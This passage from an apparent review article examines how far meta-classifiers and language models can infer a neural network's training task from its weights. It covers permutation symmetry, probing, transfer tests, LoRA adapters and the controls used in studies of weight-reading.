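That label describes the one picture the network has memorised, not a training task in the ordinary sense. All the networks are trained to do the same thing, reproduce a picture, and the training never uses the fact that one picture is a 3 and another a 7. Running the network at every pixel recovers its picture, which an ordinary image classifier can then label. There is no comparable way to recover a church detector's training pictures. A high score on this problem shows that a meta-classifier can work out what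 a network's parts do together, but not that it could name a detector's task.

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, trained each of their picture networks from its own random seed, so the units have no common order. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, tested other methods on the same collections. Guessing gives 10%:

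| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened weights, multilayer perceptron | 17.6% | 19.9% | Navon and colleagues |
| The same, with permuted copies | 29.3% | 22.8% | Navon and colleagues |
| Statistics per layer | 39.8% | 41.8% | Kahana and colleagues |
| Aligned units, multilayer perceptron | 59.0% | 47.8% | Navon and colleagues |
| Symmetric layers | 85.7% | 67.1% | Navon and colleagues |
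| Graph network | 92.3% | 72.7% | Kahana and colleagues |
| Probing, 128 inputs | 95.5% | 80.8% | Kahana and colleagues |
| Probing with generated inputs | 98.4% | 87.7% | Kahana and colleagues |

The classifier in the first row is a multilayer perceptron, like the one that scored 19% on the LeNet-5 networks. It does almost as poorly here, although the later rows show that the weights contain nearly all the information needed to identify the digit.

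### Statistics, sorting and alignment

The simplest remedy is to describe each layer by numbers that don't depend on the order of its neurons, such as the summary statistics of Unterthiner and colleagues, of which LeNet-5 would have 70. On the picture networks, statistics of this kind identify the digit 39.8% of the time, less than half as often as the best methods. They work much better for predicting an image classifier's accuracy. Kahana and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the predicted ranking of the networks is perfect and about 0 if it is random. On small CIFAR-10 networks, the statistics reached 0.914 and a graph network reached 0.935. Knowing how the neurons are connected therefore helps a great deal in identifying a stored picture but adds little in predicting a network's accuracy.

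Sorting the units of each hidden layer by their biases, and moving all their connections with them, would preserve the wiring. In the two-unit example, the original and the swapped network would then have identical rows. But this method is unstable when biases are nearly tied. If two biases are 1.00 and 1.01, a tiny change in training can reverse their order, and all the columns belonging to those two units swap even though the network has hardly changed.

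Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, analysed sorting in general, mainly for clouds of points. They derived upper limits on the difference between a model's error on new examples and its error on the training examples. For a model that sorts its inputs, the limit is at best the same as for a model with the symmetry built in, and at worst the same as for a model that ignores the symmetry. Sorting a list of single numbers achieves the best case. When each item consists of two or more numbers, every sorting rule has sudden jumps, which can lead to the worst case. This applies to filters in LeNet-5's third layer, which each have 400 incoming weights and a bias. Because these are upper limits, a sorted model may do much better in practice.

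Alignment reorders a network's hidden units to match a reference network instead of following a fixed rule. A program compares each hidden unit with every unit in the same layer of the reference and finds the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity. The similarity also depends on the order of units in the neighbouring layers, so the program goes through the layers repeatedly until the matching stops changing. Han and colleagues describe the method's original use, merging independently trained models. In Navon and colleagues' experiments, alignment raised the multilayer perceptron's accuracy on the MNIST networks from 17.6% to 59.0%, but they point out that good matchings are hard to find, especially for large networks. *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment* (2023) introduces a network trained to output the matching directly from two sets of weights. Even a perfect matching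 has limits, because two independently initialized networks may not have the same units.

### Permuted copies and Atkinson's experiment

Another approach leaves the order arbitrary and trains the meta-classifier on many different orders. The experimenter randomly permutes the hidden units of a network in the training set and adds the permuted copy with the same label. This is easy to do with any classifier, but the classifier has to learn the symmetry from examples, which can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. In the table above, permuted copies helped only a little.

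They helped far more in an experiment in Atkinson's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (2024). Atkinson started with SqueezeNet 1.1, an image network with 1.2 million weights, already trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. Atkinson replaced the last 400,000 weights with random values and retrained the network to distinguish one randomly chosen class from the other 999. Repeating this produced 60,000 target networks, about 60 per class. The meta-classifier was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 400 million weights.

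Without permuted copies, the right class was among the meta-classifier's ten best guesses for 47% of the networks it had not trained on, where chance is 1%, and it overfitted quickly. Its accuracy kept improving as Atkinson added permuted copies, up to 400 for each original. The right class was then among the top ten for 86.2% of networks, and the first guess was right for 71.3%. (Atkinson gives no first-guess figure for the earlier version.)

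This is close to Naive Bayes's 72%, but with a thousand possible answers instead of ten. Assuming equally common classes, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 6.2 bits of information about the label for Atkinson's result, compared with 1.58 for Naive Bayes. The label was probably easier to infer from these networks' weights, though, because the networks all started from the same one. Their retrained layers received input from the same unchanged earlier layers. A church detector and a golf-ball detector therefore had the same visual features available, in the same order, and the weights show which features each one relies on. LeNet-5 networks with independent starts would not have a common set of features in a common order.

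Atkinson also tested the meta-classifier on a small number of networks trained to recognise two classes instead of one. If it had learned to identify what a network detects, its top two predictions should have been those two classes. The top two included at least one correct class for 28.8% of the networks (chance is 0.4%) and both for only 1.4%. The top ten included at least one for 56.0% and both for 8.1%. These results are far better than chance, but accuracy dropped sharply for such a small change in the task.

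In another test, Atkinson reordered hidden units without moving all their connections, which scrambles what a network computes but preserves each layer's statistics. This should reduce a meta-classifier's accuracy to chance if it responds only to the network's function, and should not reduce it at all if it uses only statistics. Scrambling one layer lowered accuracy but left it well above chance, and scrambling more layers lowered it further. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from individual units whose incoming weights still show which features they use. If the symmetry account of Naive Bayes is right, the same scrambling would hardly affect that classifier's accuracy on the LeNet-5 networks.

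Atkinson's last experiment used no permuted copies. A smaller transformer learned to tell whether a tiny recurrent network, which processes text one character at a time, had been trained on runs of the letter a of any length or only on runs of even length. The transformer needed more than 100,000 example networks to do this well.

### Building the symmetry in

A meta-classifier doesn't have to learn the symmetry if its own layers respect it. For the biases of a hidden layer, Navon and colleagues use the rule

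> new value for unit i = a × bias of unit i + c × sum of all biases in the layer

where training sets a and c. With a = 2 and c = 0.5, biases of 1 and 3 become 4 and 8. If the units swap places, 3 and 1 become 8 and 4, so the output is reordered in the same way as the input. This property is called equivariance. Adding up the units at the end gives 12 in both cases, which is invariance, and a classifier can use that sum without knowing the order. An ordinary dense layer acting on LeNet-5's 84 biases would need 84 × 84 = 7,056 multipliers, while this rule has two.

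The meta-classifier handles weights between two hidden layers similarly, summing over all the connections into a unit and all the connections out of it. It also adds information about each unit's incoming weights to the same unit's outgoing weights. This preserves which incoming and outgoing weights belong to the same unit, which layer statistics discard. In the two-unit example, multiplying each unit's input weight by its output weight and adding the results gives 2 × 4 + (−1) × (−5) = 13, whatever the order of the units. After the faulty swap, the same calculation gives (−1) × 4 + 2 × (−5) = −14.

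Navon and colleagues prove that every linear layer with this symmetry can be built from sums, copies and ordinary dense connections, and that stacks of these layers can approximate the target network's output on a given input. Their design must be adapted to each architecture, and they found it hard to train on some problems. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) addresses the first difficulty with an algorithm that constructs the layers from a description of the symmetries.

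Graph networks avoid the difficulty by treating each unit as a node that holds its bias, and each connection as an edge that holds its weight. In each round, every node sums messages computed from its neighbours' values and the weights on the connecting edges, then uses the sum to update its own value. Permuting the units in a layer does not change the result, because the same rule updates every node in the layer and the order of the messages does not affect their sum. The same graph network can also process networks of different shapes.

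Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space*, identify a flaw in updating all the nodes at once. Consider a chain of two units with weights 3 and 5 and biases 2 and 1. Ignoring the activation function, it computes 1 + 5(2 + 3x). In the first round, the second node receives 5 × 2 = 10 from the first node's bias. In the second round, it receives that 10 again as part of the full signal, 5(2 + 3x), so the result would naturally be 10 too large. Wu and colleagues instead process the layers one at a time, in the order the target network computes them. In a comparison of small graph networks, this raised accuracy on networks that store CIFAR-10 pictures from 44.7% to 54.0%.

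Their full system scores much higher. The older designs in their comparison include the symmetric layers of *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) and the attention-based version in *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023):

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* | 92.9% | 75.6% | 46.6% | 20.6% |
| *Neural Functional Transformers* | 98.5% | 79.3% | 63.4% | 31.3% |
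| Graph transformer, all nodes updated at once | 96.8% | 85.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | 98.6% | 90.6% | 73.2% | 42.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1% |

All the methods had ten encodings of each image. The 73.2% comes partly from training on the original pictures, as well as from better handling of the weights. Wu and colleagues first train their system to redraw the original picture from the weights, then train a classifier on what it has learned. When the system learned to reproduce the weights instead of the picture, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.3%. Someone examining an unknown network would not normally have the original pictures.

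In *Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification*, Janik and Byra (2026) instead start every picture network from the same learned weights, so that units in the same position remain comparable, and classify the changes. They also adjust those starting weights to make the finished networks easier to classify. Accuracy is 99.1% on MNIST and 65.0% on CIFAR-10 (69.1% with a larger model and altered copies of the images). Without the adjustment, CIFAR-10 accuracy is 55.4%. An outside examiner has no such influence over how a network was trained.

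### Does probing use the weights alone?

Probing ignores the list of weights and runs the target network f on a fixed set of inputs, the probes p_1 to p_k. A classifier C then predicts the label from the outputs:

> predicted label = C(f(p_1), f(p_2), …, f(p_k))

Training adjusts both C and the probes, while the target networks' weights stay fixed. Permuting a target network's hidden units has no effect because it doesn't change the network's outputs.

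For a network that stores a picture, each probe is a point in the picture. With 128 probes, the classifier gets the network's output at as many points as about 16% of an MNIST image's 784 pixels. Kahana and colleagues show that this is often enough for a person to recognise the digit. They also found that probes learned one by one were no better than random ones. Their improved version uses a small network to generate all the probes together, which raised accuracy to 98.4%.

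Whether probing counts as using "weights alone" depends on the claim. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the network, and random probes require no outside data. The outputs are then a function of the weights, so a correct prediction does show that the weights contain information about the label. But probing would work just as well through an interface that hides the weights, so its success doesn't show that reading the weights reveals anything that testing the network would not. Kahana and colleagues compare reading the weights to static analysis of software, which examines a program's code, and probing to dynamic analysis, which runs the program and observes its behavior. In one comparison, Wu and colleagues removed probes from rival graph networks because they considered probing a shortcut. But their own method imitates a run of the target network, so the boundary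 between the two approaches is blurry.

The distinction matters most for behaviour that appears only on unusual inputs. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, almost any 2q + 1 probes determine the whole function, where q is the number of weights. For a network the size of LeNet-5, that is 182,963 probes. With ReLU, no finite number is enough, because two networks can agree on every probe and still differ between them.

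Recording the hidden units' activations as well as the outputs reduces the number of probes needed. In a fully connected network with tanh units, the weights can almost always be calculated using slightly more probes than the widest layer has units. Recording activations requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal activations. On the picture networks, the gain over using outputs alone was small, with 58.0% against 57.0% on CIFAR-10. Other methods, such as those in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) and *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026), multiply a single layer's weights by learned vectors without running the whole network.

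### The missing comparison

Kurtenbach and Shamir cite Navon and colleagues and offer their scores as a baseline for future algorithms, but they tried none of these methods. Nobody else appears to have published such a comparison on their collection. Running a symmetric or graph-based meta-classifier on the same split would show how much information in the weights was missed by the classifier that reached 72% accuracy.

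The meta-classifier probably misses much of the information about the task that the weights contain. Feeding the same few hundred labelled Imagenette pictures to each target network, and noting which of the ten classes produced the highest average output, would probably identify the task of most networks. Even the chain-saw detectors have learned something about their target. Because the pictures are fixed in advance, the result depends only on the weights, so the weights must contain most of the 3.32 bits needed to name the task. It is unknown how much of this information a meta-classifier can extract without the pictures.

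These methods are also better at predicting performance, so a higher score would not show whether the meta-classifier detects a task's subject or its difficulty. The probing method of Sarangi and colleagues that uses hidden activations reaches a Kendall's τ of 0.965 on the CIFAR-10 networks where layer statistics scored 0.914. The comparison would therefore be most informative for the church, golf-ball and English springer detectors, which are almost equally accurate.

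## Whether the result carries over to other networks

The 3,000 networks that Kurtenbach and Shamir held out came from the same collection as the 7,000 in their training set. A meta-classifier would be far more useful if it also worked on networks from elsewhere. Whether it does may depend on what is different about them:

| What changes | Example, for a meta-classifier trained on the LeNet-5 collection |
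|---|---|
| Seed | A church detector trained in the same way from a new random start |
| Dataset | A church detector trained on other photographs, or a bicycle detector |
| Architecture | A church detector with eight filters in its first layer instead of six |
| Ancestor | A church detector made by training an existing network further |

The number of candidate tasks matters too, because a meta-classifier that can tell ten tasks apart may fail with a hundred.

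A test of transfer must keep some datasets, architectures or ancestor networks entirely out of the meta-classifier's training set. Variety within the training set is not enough, because a meta-classifier can do well on a mixture of networks with six to ten layers and still fail on one with eleven.

A random split tests a predictor only on new seeds, and even that test can mislead. Unterthiner and colleagues criticise an earlier study that predicted the gap between a network's training and test accuracy. That study used three networks for each combination of training settings, differing only in their seeds, and did not keep the three on the same side of the split. The variance of the gap was about a hundred times smaller among such networks than in the whole collection, so a predictor could score well just by recognising the settings. Unterthiner and colleagues avoided this by using one seed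 per combination.

### From five candidate tasks to a hundred

The networks in *MLDS*, the 2021 collection, are recurrent, so they process input one step at a time. Each imitates a simple machine that turns a series of commands into a series of outputs. With five possible machines, Naive Bayes identified the right one 99% of the time and a random forest 100%, compared with 20% for guessing. With 100 randomly generated automata (machines that move between a limited number of internal states), Naive Bayes was right 23% of the time, the random forest 5% and a multilayer perceptron 46%, compared with 1% for guessing.

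A simple model can show how much of this drop comes from the longer list of answers. Suppose a meta-classifier gives every candidate task a score, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the right task scores d higher on average than the others. With m tasks, the right one gets the top score with probability

> P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a given wrong task scores below x. An accuracy of 99% with five tasks corresponds to a d of about 4. With the same d and 100 tasks, accuracy would still be about 91%. The longer list therefore explains only a small part of the drop, and the automata must be harder for Naive Bayes to tell apart in the first place.

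One possible reason is that the automata resemble one another more, since they all follow some common rules, according to MLC@Home, the volunteer-computing project that trained the networks. Another is that their networks have 136,846 weights instead of 4,364, and a different kind of recurrent layer. A third is that the five original machines vary in difficulty, from trivially easy to hard to learn even in thousands of epochs. All five kinds of network have the same shape, so the machine can't be identified from the interface, but it might be identified from how hard it was to learn. Running Naive Bayes on just five of the 100 automata, where the model predicts an accuracy of about 71%, would help to separate these explanations.

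The perceptron's 46% is arguably a better result than the 72% on the LeNet-5 networks. By the same model, it is equivalent to about 78% with ten tasks, and by Fano's inequality it implies at least 2.07 bits of information about the label, compared with at least 1.58 for the 72%. On the LeNet-5 networks, a perceptron was the second-worst of six methods, so the best classifier for one collection is evidently a poor guide to the best one for another.

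MLC@Home's description does not mention seeds, so the networks may have shared starting weights, which would make the problem considerably easier.

### What a dataset can give away

In 2020, Eilertsen and colleagues used meta-classifiers to predict several labels besides the dataset, including the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the activation function and the method of drawing the starting weights. For networks of a single architecture, a deep meta-classifier predicted all of the labels fairly well except the batch size (the number of examples per training step), which was hard to recover.

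Other meta-classifiers were trained on slices of 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network. Because every slice has the same length, the networks could range from 20,000 to 390,000 weights. These meta-classifiers still beat guessing on most labels. The initialization method was the easiest to predict, and the dataset was easier to predict from convolutional layers than from fully connected ones. Even the size of the convolutional filters was partly predictable from fully connected weights alone. But the training and test networks came from the same random mixture of architectures, so this is evidence that one meta-classifier can handle varied architectures, not that it would work on an unfamiliar one.

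Telling an MNIST network from a CIFAR-10 network is also much easier than telling a church detector from a golf-ball detector. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are greyscale, and Eilertsen and colleagues copied each grey picture into all three colour channels. A first-layer filter has a red, a green and a blue weight for every position, and in a grey picture all three multiply the same number. The slope of the loss is then the same for all three, so training moves them by the same amount:

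> red weight − green weight after training = red weight − green weight before training

In colour pictures the channels differ, so their weights drift apart. Unless random colour changes or noise in the training pictures hide this difference, a meta-classifier could separate the two greyscale datasets from the three colour ones without learning anything about digits or clothes. The datasets also differ in size, with 55,000 training pictures for MNIST and 5,000 for STL-10. The most useful features for a linear classifier identifying the dataset were the largest differences between neighbouring first-layer weights, which Eilertsen and colleagues link to the strength of edges in the pictures.

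The LeNet-5 collection has none of these clues, because every task uses pictures from Imagenette. That makes Kurtenbach and Shamir's result harder to achieve than naming a network's dataset, so success at the easier task is weak evidence that their result could be repeated on other networks.

More recently, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCLIP*, trained 100 convolutional networks on each of 20 datasets, which include medical scans, aerial photographs and symbols. They compressed each network into a short summary and classified it by its nearest neighbours. This identified the correct dataset 77% of the time, and 98% after they also trained the summaries to match summaries of the datasets, compared with 5% for guessing. The same caution applies here because they kept five snapshots of every network, from consecutive epochs. The figures are meaningful only if no network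 has snapshots in both the training and test sets.

### Networks trained on unfamiliar data

A classifier that can name only ten tasks cannot identify the task of a network trained for something else, such as detecting bicycles. Accuracy, however, can be measured on any dataset, so Unterthiner and colleagues could test transfer directly. They trained a predictor of accuracy on networks from one of four datasets and applied it, unchanged, to networks from another. Kendall's τ, which measures how well a predicted ranking matches the true one, was between 0.60 and 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 for new networks from the same dataset. A τ of 0.60 means the predictor puts about 80% of pairs of networks in the right order. The predicted accuracies were often far off, because networks reach different accuracies on different datasets.

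A predictor trained on the small CIFAR-10 networks also worked on 216 much larger networks of a different design, though less well. It used only 14 statistics of the last layer, which every architecture has. τ was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three network widths, so the predictor ordered between 64% and 80% of pairs correctly.

This is real transfer, but it is also a reason for caution when inferring training tasks. Good and bad performance seem to leave similar marks in networks trained on quite different data. A meta-classifier that relies on task difficulty could therefore apply the same rule to new networks and be systematically wrong about them; for example, it might label every badly trained detector a chain-saw detector.

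Asefaw and colleagues tried the reverse problem, finding a suitable network for an unfamiliar dataset. Given pictures from one of six datasets left out of training, their system chose the network whose summary matched them most closely. The chosen networks averaged 26.3% accuracy on the new data, compared with about 23.5% for untrained networks. After one epoch of further training they reached 55.6%, compared with about 44% for networks trained from scratch. The chosen networks were useful starting points, but these results don't show that the system recognised what the new datasets were about. All the networks in each test had the same architecture, which the paper lists as a limitation.

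Most work on unfamiliar architectures addresses problems other than inferring the training task. *CrossGMN* (2026) describes a graph network that converts the weights of one architecture to fit another, and measures success as a speed-up, where 1 means no gain. After training on networks that store MNIST pictures, the graph network achieved speed-ups of 2.2 to 3.8 on networks that store Fashion-MNIST pictures. When the source networks were wider and deeper than any in its training set, the speed-up was 1.06, and only 51% of cases showed any gain. At least in this test, the graph network handled a new dataset much better than a new architecture.

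### Why a shared ancestor makes the problem easier

Suppose a network has two hidden units with input weights 2 and −1. Training on task A changes them to 2.1 and −1.1, and training on task B changes them to 1.9 and −0.9. If every network starts from these weights, the first weight ends above 2 for task A and below 2 for task B, so a single threshold identifies the task.

If every network starts from its own random weights, the same two units can appear in either order:

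| Task | One order | The other order |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1, −1.1 | −1.1, 2.1 |
| B | 1.9, −0.9 | −0.9, 1.9 |

Each column now averages 0.5 for both tasks, and each pair adds up to 1, so no threshold on a weighted sum can separate the tasks.

The symmetry argument about Naive Bayes and logistic regression depends on a random start that treats all hidden units alike. A shared ancestor removes that condition, because its fifth filter is a particular filter, and in every descendant the fifth filter began as a copy of it. After one step of training with the same step size, the average difference between two tasks is

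> mean weight under A − mean weight under B = −step size × (slope under A − slope under B)

where both slopes are measured at the ancestor's weights. Each column can therefore have its own mean for each task, which is just what a linear classifier needs. The correspondence loosens as training goes on, but it can last a long time. Zhu and colleagues could still detect it in a language model after 750 billion tokens of further training.

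*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* isolates this effect in an experiment. The researchers trained two sets of 500 small image networks, each network on 25 classes chosen at random from the same 50. In one set, each network started from its own random weights. In the other, they all started from the same network, which had been trained for one epoch on 25 different classes. A linear meta-classifier then predicted, for each of the 50 classes, whether a network had been trained on it. Its accuracy was 84.4% for the networks that started from the same network and 50.2% for the others, compared with 50% for guessing.

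The two sets have equally many networks and columns, so overfitting alone can't explain the gap. The result fits the symmetry account well. The experiment doesn't show whether the epoch of shared training was necessary. Training a third set from identical but untrained weights would test this.

Adding networks from other ancestors to the training set lowered the meta-classifier's accuracy. With 350 training networks from one family, accuracy on that family was 84.4%. It fell to 75.2% with 350 more from a second family and to 68.6% with a third family, then rose to 72.4% with a fourth. A column that indicates a class in one family may indicate something else in another, but a linear classifier has only one coefficient for each column.

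The study then turned to four large pretrained image models with 1,000 descendants each. The researchers fine-tuned every descendant on a random half of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and tested the meta-classifiers on the same kind of yes-or-no question:

| Ancestor | Statistics per layer | Linear classifier | ProbeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 63.1% | 71.3% | 84.2% |
| DINO | 51.1% | 61.4% | 70.5% |
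| MAE | 50.2% | 66.6% | 76.5% |
| Supervised ViT | 52.2% | 66.3% | 88.5% |

ProbeX, the method the study introduces, multiplies the weights of one layer by learned vectors. Its scores are not comparable with the 72% for Naive Bayes, because guessing is right half the time here. They are better evidence in one respect that a meta-classifier can detect the content of training data, because two random halves of CIFAR-100 are about equally hard to classify, which makes difficulty a much weaker clue than in the LeNet-5 collection. Statistics of the weights, which would reveal general differences in spread, are close to useless for three of the four families.

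ProbeX has to be trained separately for each family of networks. A simple rule assigns a new network to the family whose average weights are closest to its own, and this rule made no errors in the study's tests. A network from an unfamiliar family needs a newly trained meta-classifier. A few meta-classifiers could still cover many models, because 20 families account for half of the roughly 250,000 models that the researchers examined on Hugging Face, the main public library of models.

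### Adapters for large models

Many people who customise a large model publish only an adapter, a small set of changes to its weights. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a layer's weight matrix W as it is and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

> new weights = W + BA

The number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A, is called the rank.

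*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* includes 10,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. Each adapter was trained on five to ten pictures of one category. The researchers trained ProbeX to turn an adapter's weights into the list of numbers that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, assigns to the category's name. A new adapter is given the name whose numbers are closest to ProbeX's output, even if that name did not occur in training. ProbeX was right 89.8% of the time on 30 unseen categories, mostly animal breeds, and 50.5% of the time on a more varied set of 150, where guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

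This is the best evidence so far that a meta-classifier can identify kinds of training data that were absent from its own training. But all the adapters belong to one model, and in preliminary experiments the same approach did not work for unseen classes in the CIFAR-100 networks. The researchers suspect that Stable Diffusion is easier because some of its layers connect images with text.

Even adapters for the same model are not automatically comparable. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA unchanged, and any invertible matrix G gives another equivalent pair, BG and G⁻¹A. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity by splitting the product BA into separate directions, ordered by strength. They tested whether a meta-classifier could then name attributes of the training data, such as facial features, traits of birds or emotions in text. Their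 score is the probability of ranking an adapter that has the attribute above one that lacks it, so guessing gives 50%:

| Adapters trained on | Perceptron, B and A as stored | GLNet | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 51.6% | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| Birds | 47.8% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
| Emotions in text | 49.4% | 47.8% | 61.3% |

GLNet is an earlier design with the symmetry built into its layers. The perceptron did no better than guessing on any of the three collections, although every adapter in a collection modifies the same model. Starting from the same base model helps only if the stored numbers also have the same meaning from one network to the next.

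Han, Neri and colleagues also trained W2T on face adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on adapters for version 1.5. It scored 89.2%, compared with 89.3% when trained on adapters for version 1.5. The two versions are closely related, so the test changes the base model only slightly and isn't evidence about unrelated models.

For language models the results are weaker. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, made 36 adapters for one small language model, two for each of 18 datasets covering medicine, code, mathematics, stories and text in other languages. Logistic regression on 48 statistics of the weights always identified an adapter's dataset after training on the other adapter for that dataset. It was still always right when Rane added a third adapter per dataset, trained on a fresh sample of the data, so it had not merely recognised particular training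 examples.

Naming the domain of a dataset that was missing from the training set was much harder. The same statistics gave the right domain for 15 of the 36 adapters, or 42%, compared with 20% for guessing. Two adapters for the same dataset are hardly independent, and an interval that allows for this runs from 19% to 64%, which includes chance. The model's internal activations and its written answers did better, at 61% and 64%. Rane thinks the statistics may explain the lower accuracy, since they record how strong the changes are but not their directions.

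Transfer to new seeds can easily be mistaken for transfer to new datasets. In an early trial by Rane, logistic regression classified every test adapter's domain correctly, but the test adapters differed from the training adapters only in their seeds. A control with shuffled labels showed that the classifier was recognising each dataset and had memorised its domain.

Predictions from the weight statistics were also unreliable when the rank changed from 16 to 8 or 64. They were right about the domain for only three of ten such adapters, and labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical. Predictions based on the adapted models' written answers gave each dataset the same domain at ranks 8, 16 and 64.

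### What nobody has tested

Meta-classifiers can identify the training tasks of networks trained from new seeds within a collection, and sometimes can do so for new categories when all the networks derive from one model. Nobody appears to have shown that this works for an architecture absent from the meta-classifier's training data, or for networks derived from an unrelated model. The 72% accuracy would have to hold in both cases to apply to image networks in general.

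Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. Training a hundred new church detectors on photographs from outside Imagenette would show whether Naive Bayes recognises church detectors in general or only those trained on Imagenette's pictures. Changing the number of first-layer filters from six to eight would test a small change in architecture. That test would use the 269 sums per network instead of the raw columns, with each sum divided by the number of weights in its group because the groups would grow.

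Testing whether a meta-classifier can identify tasks it wasn't trained on requires a collection that covers more tasks, because ten are too few for it to learn how weights relate to the meaning of a label. Atkinson's 60,000 networks cover a thousand classes. A researcher could hold out a hundred of those classes, train a meta-classifier on the others to match weights to class names, and test whether it can name the held-out classes. Even if it could, the result would only cover networks derived from a single SqueezeNet.

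## Language models that read weights as text

The meta-classifiers described so far all learned from labelled networks, but a general-purpose language model can infer a training task without such training. An experimenter prints a network's weights as rows of numbers, pastes them into a prompt and asks what the training task was. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answers such questions surprisingly well. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that follow-up studies covered robotics, quantum circuits and medical imaging within the month.

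Naive Bayes could learn what a church detector's weights look like only from the church detectors in its training set. A language model was also trained on papers, manuals and code, so it can use information about which public benchmarks exist, how many inputs each one has, and how common software draws starting weights. It also isn't limited to the ten labels naive Bayes chose from. But it may give a correct answer without using the weights, because the prompt has to describe the network's layers, and the number and kind of inputs and outputs may be enough to suggest a famous benchmark.

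Without a list of m candidate tasks, chance level is not simply 1/m, so the experimenter has to measure how often the model gives the same answer when the weights are missing or meaningless. The samples are also small. These studies typically ask about a handful of networks several times each, and answers about the same network are not independent, so twenty answers about four networks amount to fewer than twenty independent tests.

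Showing the model labelled examples as well would take a very large amount of text. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) measured 2.6 to 4.6 tokens per weight for Claude Opus 5.5, depending on how the numbers are printed. One LeNet-5 from the Kurtenbach and Shamir collection would fill at least 240,000 tokens, and the collection's 7,000 training networks would fill about 1.7 billion.

### Four games named from the first layer

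Takehi and colleagues gave Astra four small networks that had learned by trial and error to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. Astra had no tools and no list of candidate games. It named all four correctly and was 99% confident about Breakout.

The original post reports between one and four attempts for most of its tests, and Kundu points out that it states no grading rules or controls. The prompts provide one control, though, because Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, compared them and found that they differed only in the weights. Neither the wording nor the interface can therefore explain four different correct answers. Even someone who knew the four possible games and guessed each time would have only a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four right.

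The information is not hard to find, however. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, notes that each input to these networks stands for one grid cell and one labelled role, such as "agent" or "moving objects". With 100 cells, five roles and 32 hidden units, the first layer has 16,000 connections, 93% of the network's 17,253 weights. Goedecke took the 32 weights leaving each input, calculated the square root of the sum of their squares, and drew the results as a map of the grid. For Breakout, the agent's weights form a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves. Goedecke thinks a person could name at least three of the games from such maps.

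Those 32 weights are interchangeable, and the sum of their squares is the quantity Q that Naive Bayes would use for the group. Each group belongs to a fixed, labelled place on the board, whereas LeNet-5's first-layer filters slide across the whole picture, so a map of their weights would show a 5 × 5 patch and not where the church stands.

According to Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, Astra explained its answer for Breakout in the same way, saying that the agent's weights lie along the bottom row, so the agent must be a paddle. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) adds the missing control, which was to shuffle the weights. Astra and Opus 5.5 both named the game almost perfectly from the real weights, but only at chance from the shuffled ones. The paper concludes that this kind of reading currently amounts to reading the layout of the input layer. Willison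 ran a much smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop, and it recognised Breakout, Pong and a game like Pac-Man in roughly an hour each.

The other reading tests in the original post are harder to interpret. Astra correctly named the shape that each of three image generators draws, but Maier notes that the last layer of such a network maps hidden units to pixels, so its weights are already close to pictures. For three language models that read one character at a time, Astra named the training language in six of six attempts, though its confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62 with three candidates. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, adds that in this test Astra analysed the weights with Python instead of reading them as text. (Takehi and colleagues also had Astra repair networks and write new ones, which are different skills.)

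### Controls for a reader with background knowledge

Later studies added controls that change one thing about the network or the prompt and compare the answers:

| Control | What stays the same | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the weights | The description of the network | If the answer is still right, the description was enough |
| Use an untrained network | Interface and wording | If the model still names a task, it does so whatever the weights are |
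| Permute the hidden units | Everything the network computes | If the answer changes, it may have depended on an arbitrary order |
| Shuffle the weights within each array | The shape and the values | If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on where the values were |
| Reorder the outputs | The computation, apart from the order of the answers | If the class names stay at their old positions, they came from a remembered list |
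| Change the interface | The task | If the answer follows the new shape, the shape suggested it |

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer is not always due to the control. Each condition therefore needs several attempts, but only some of the studies included them.

### When the interface suggests the answer

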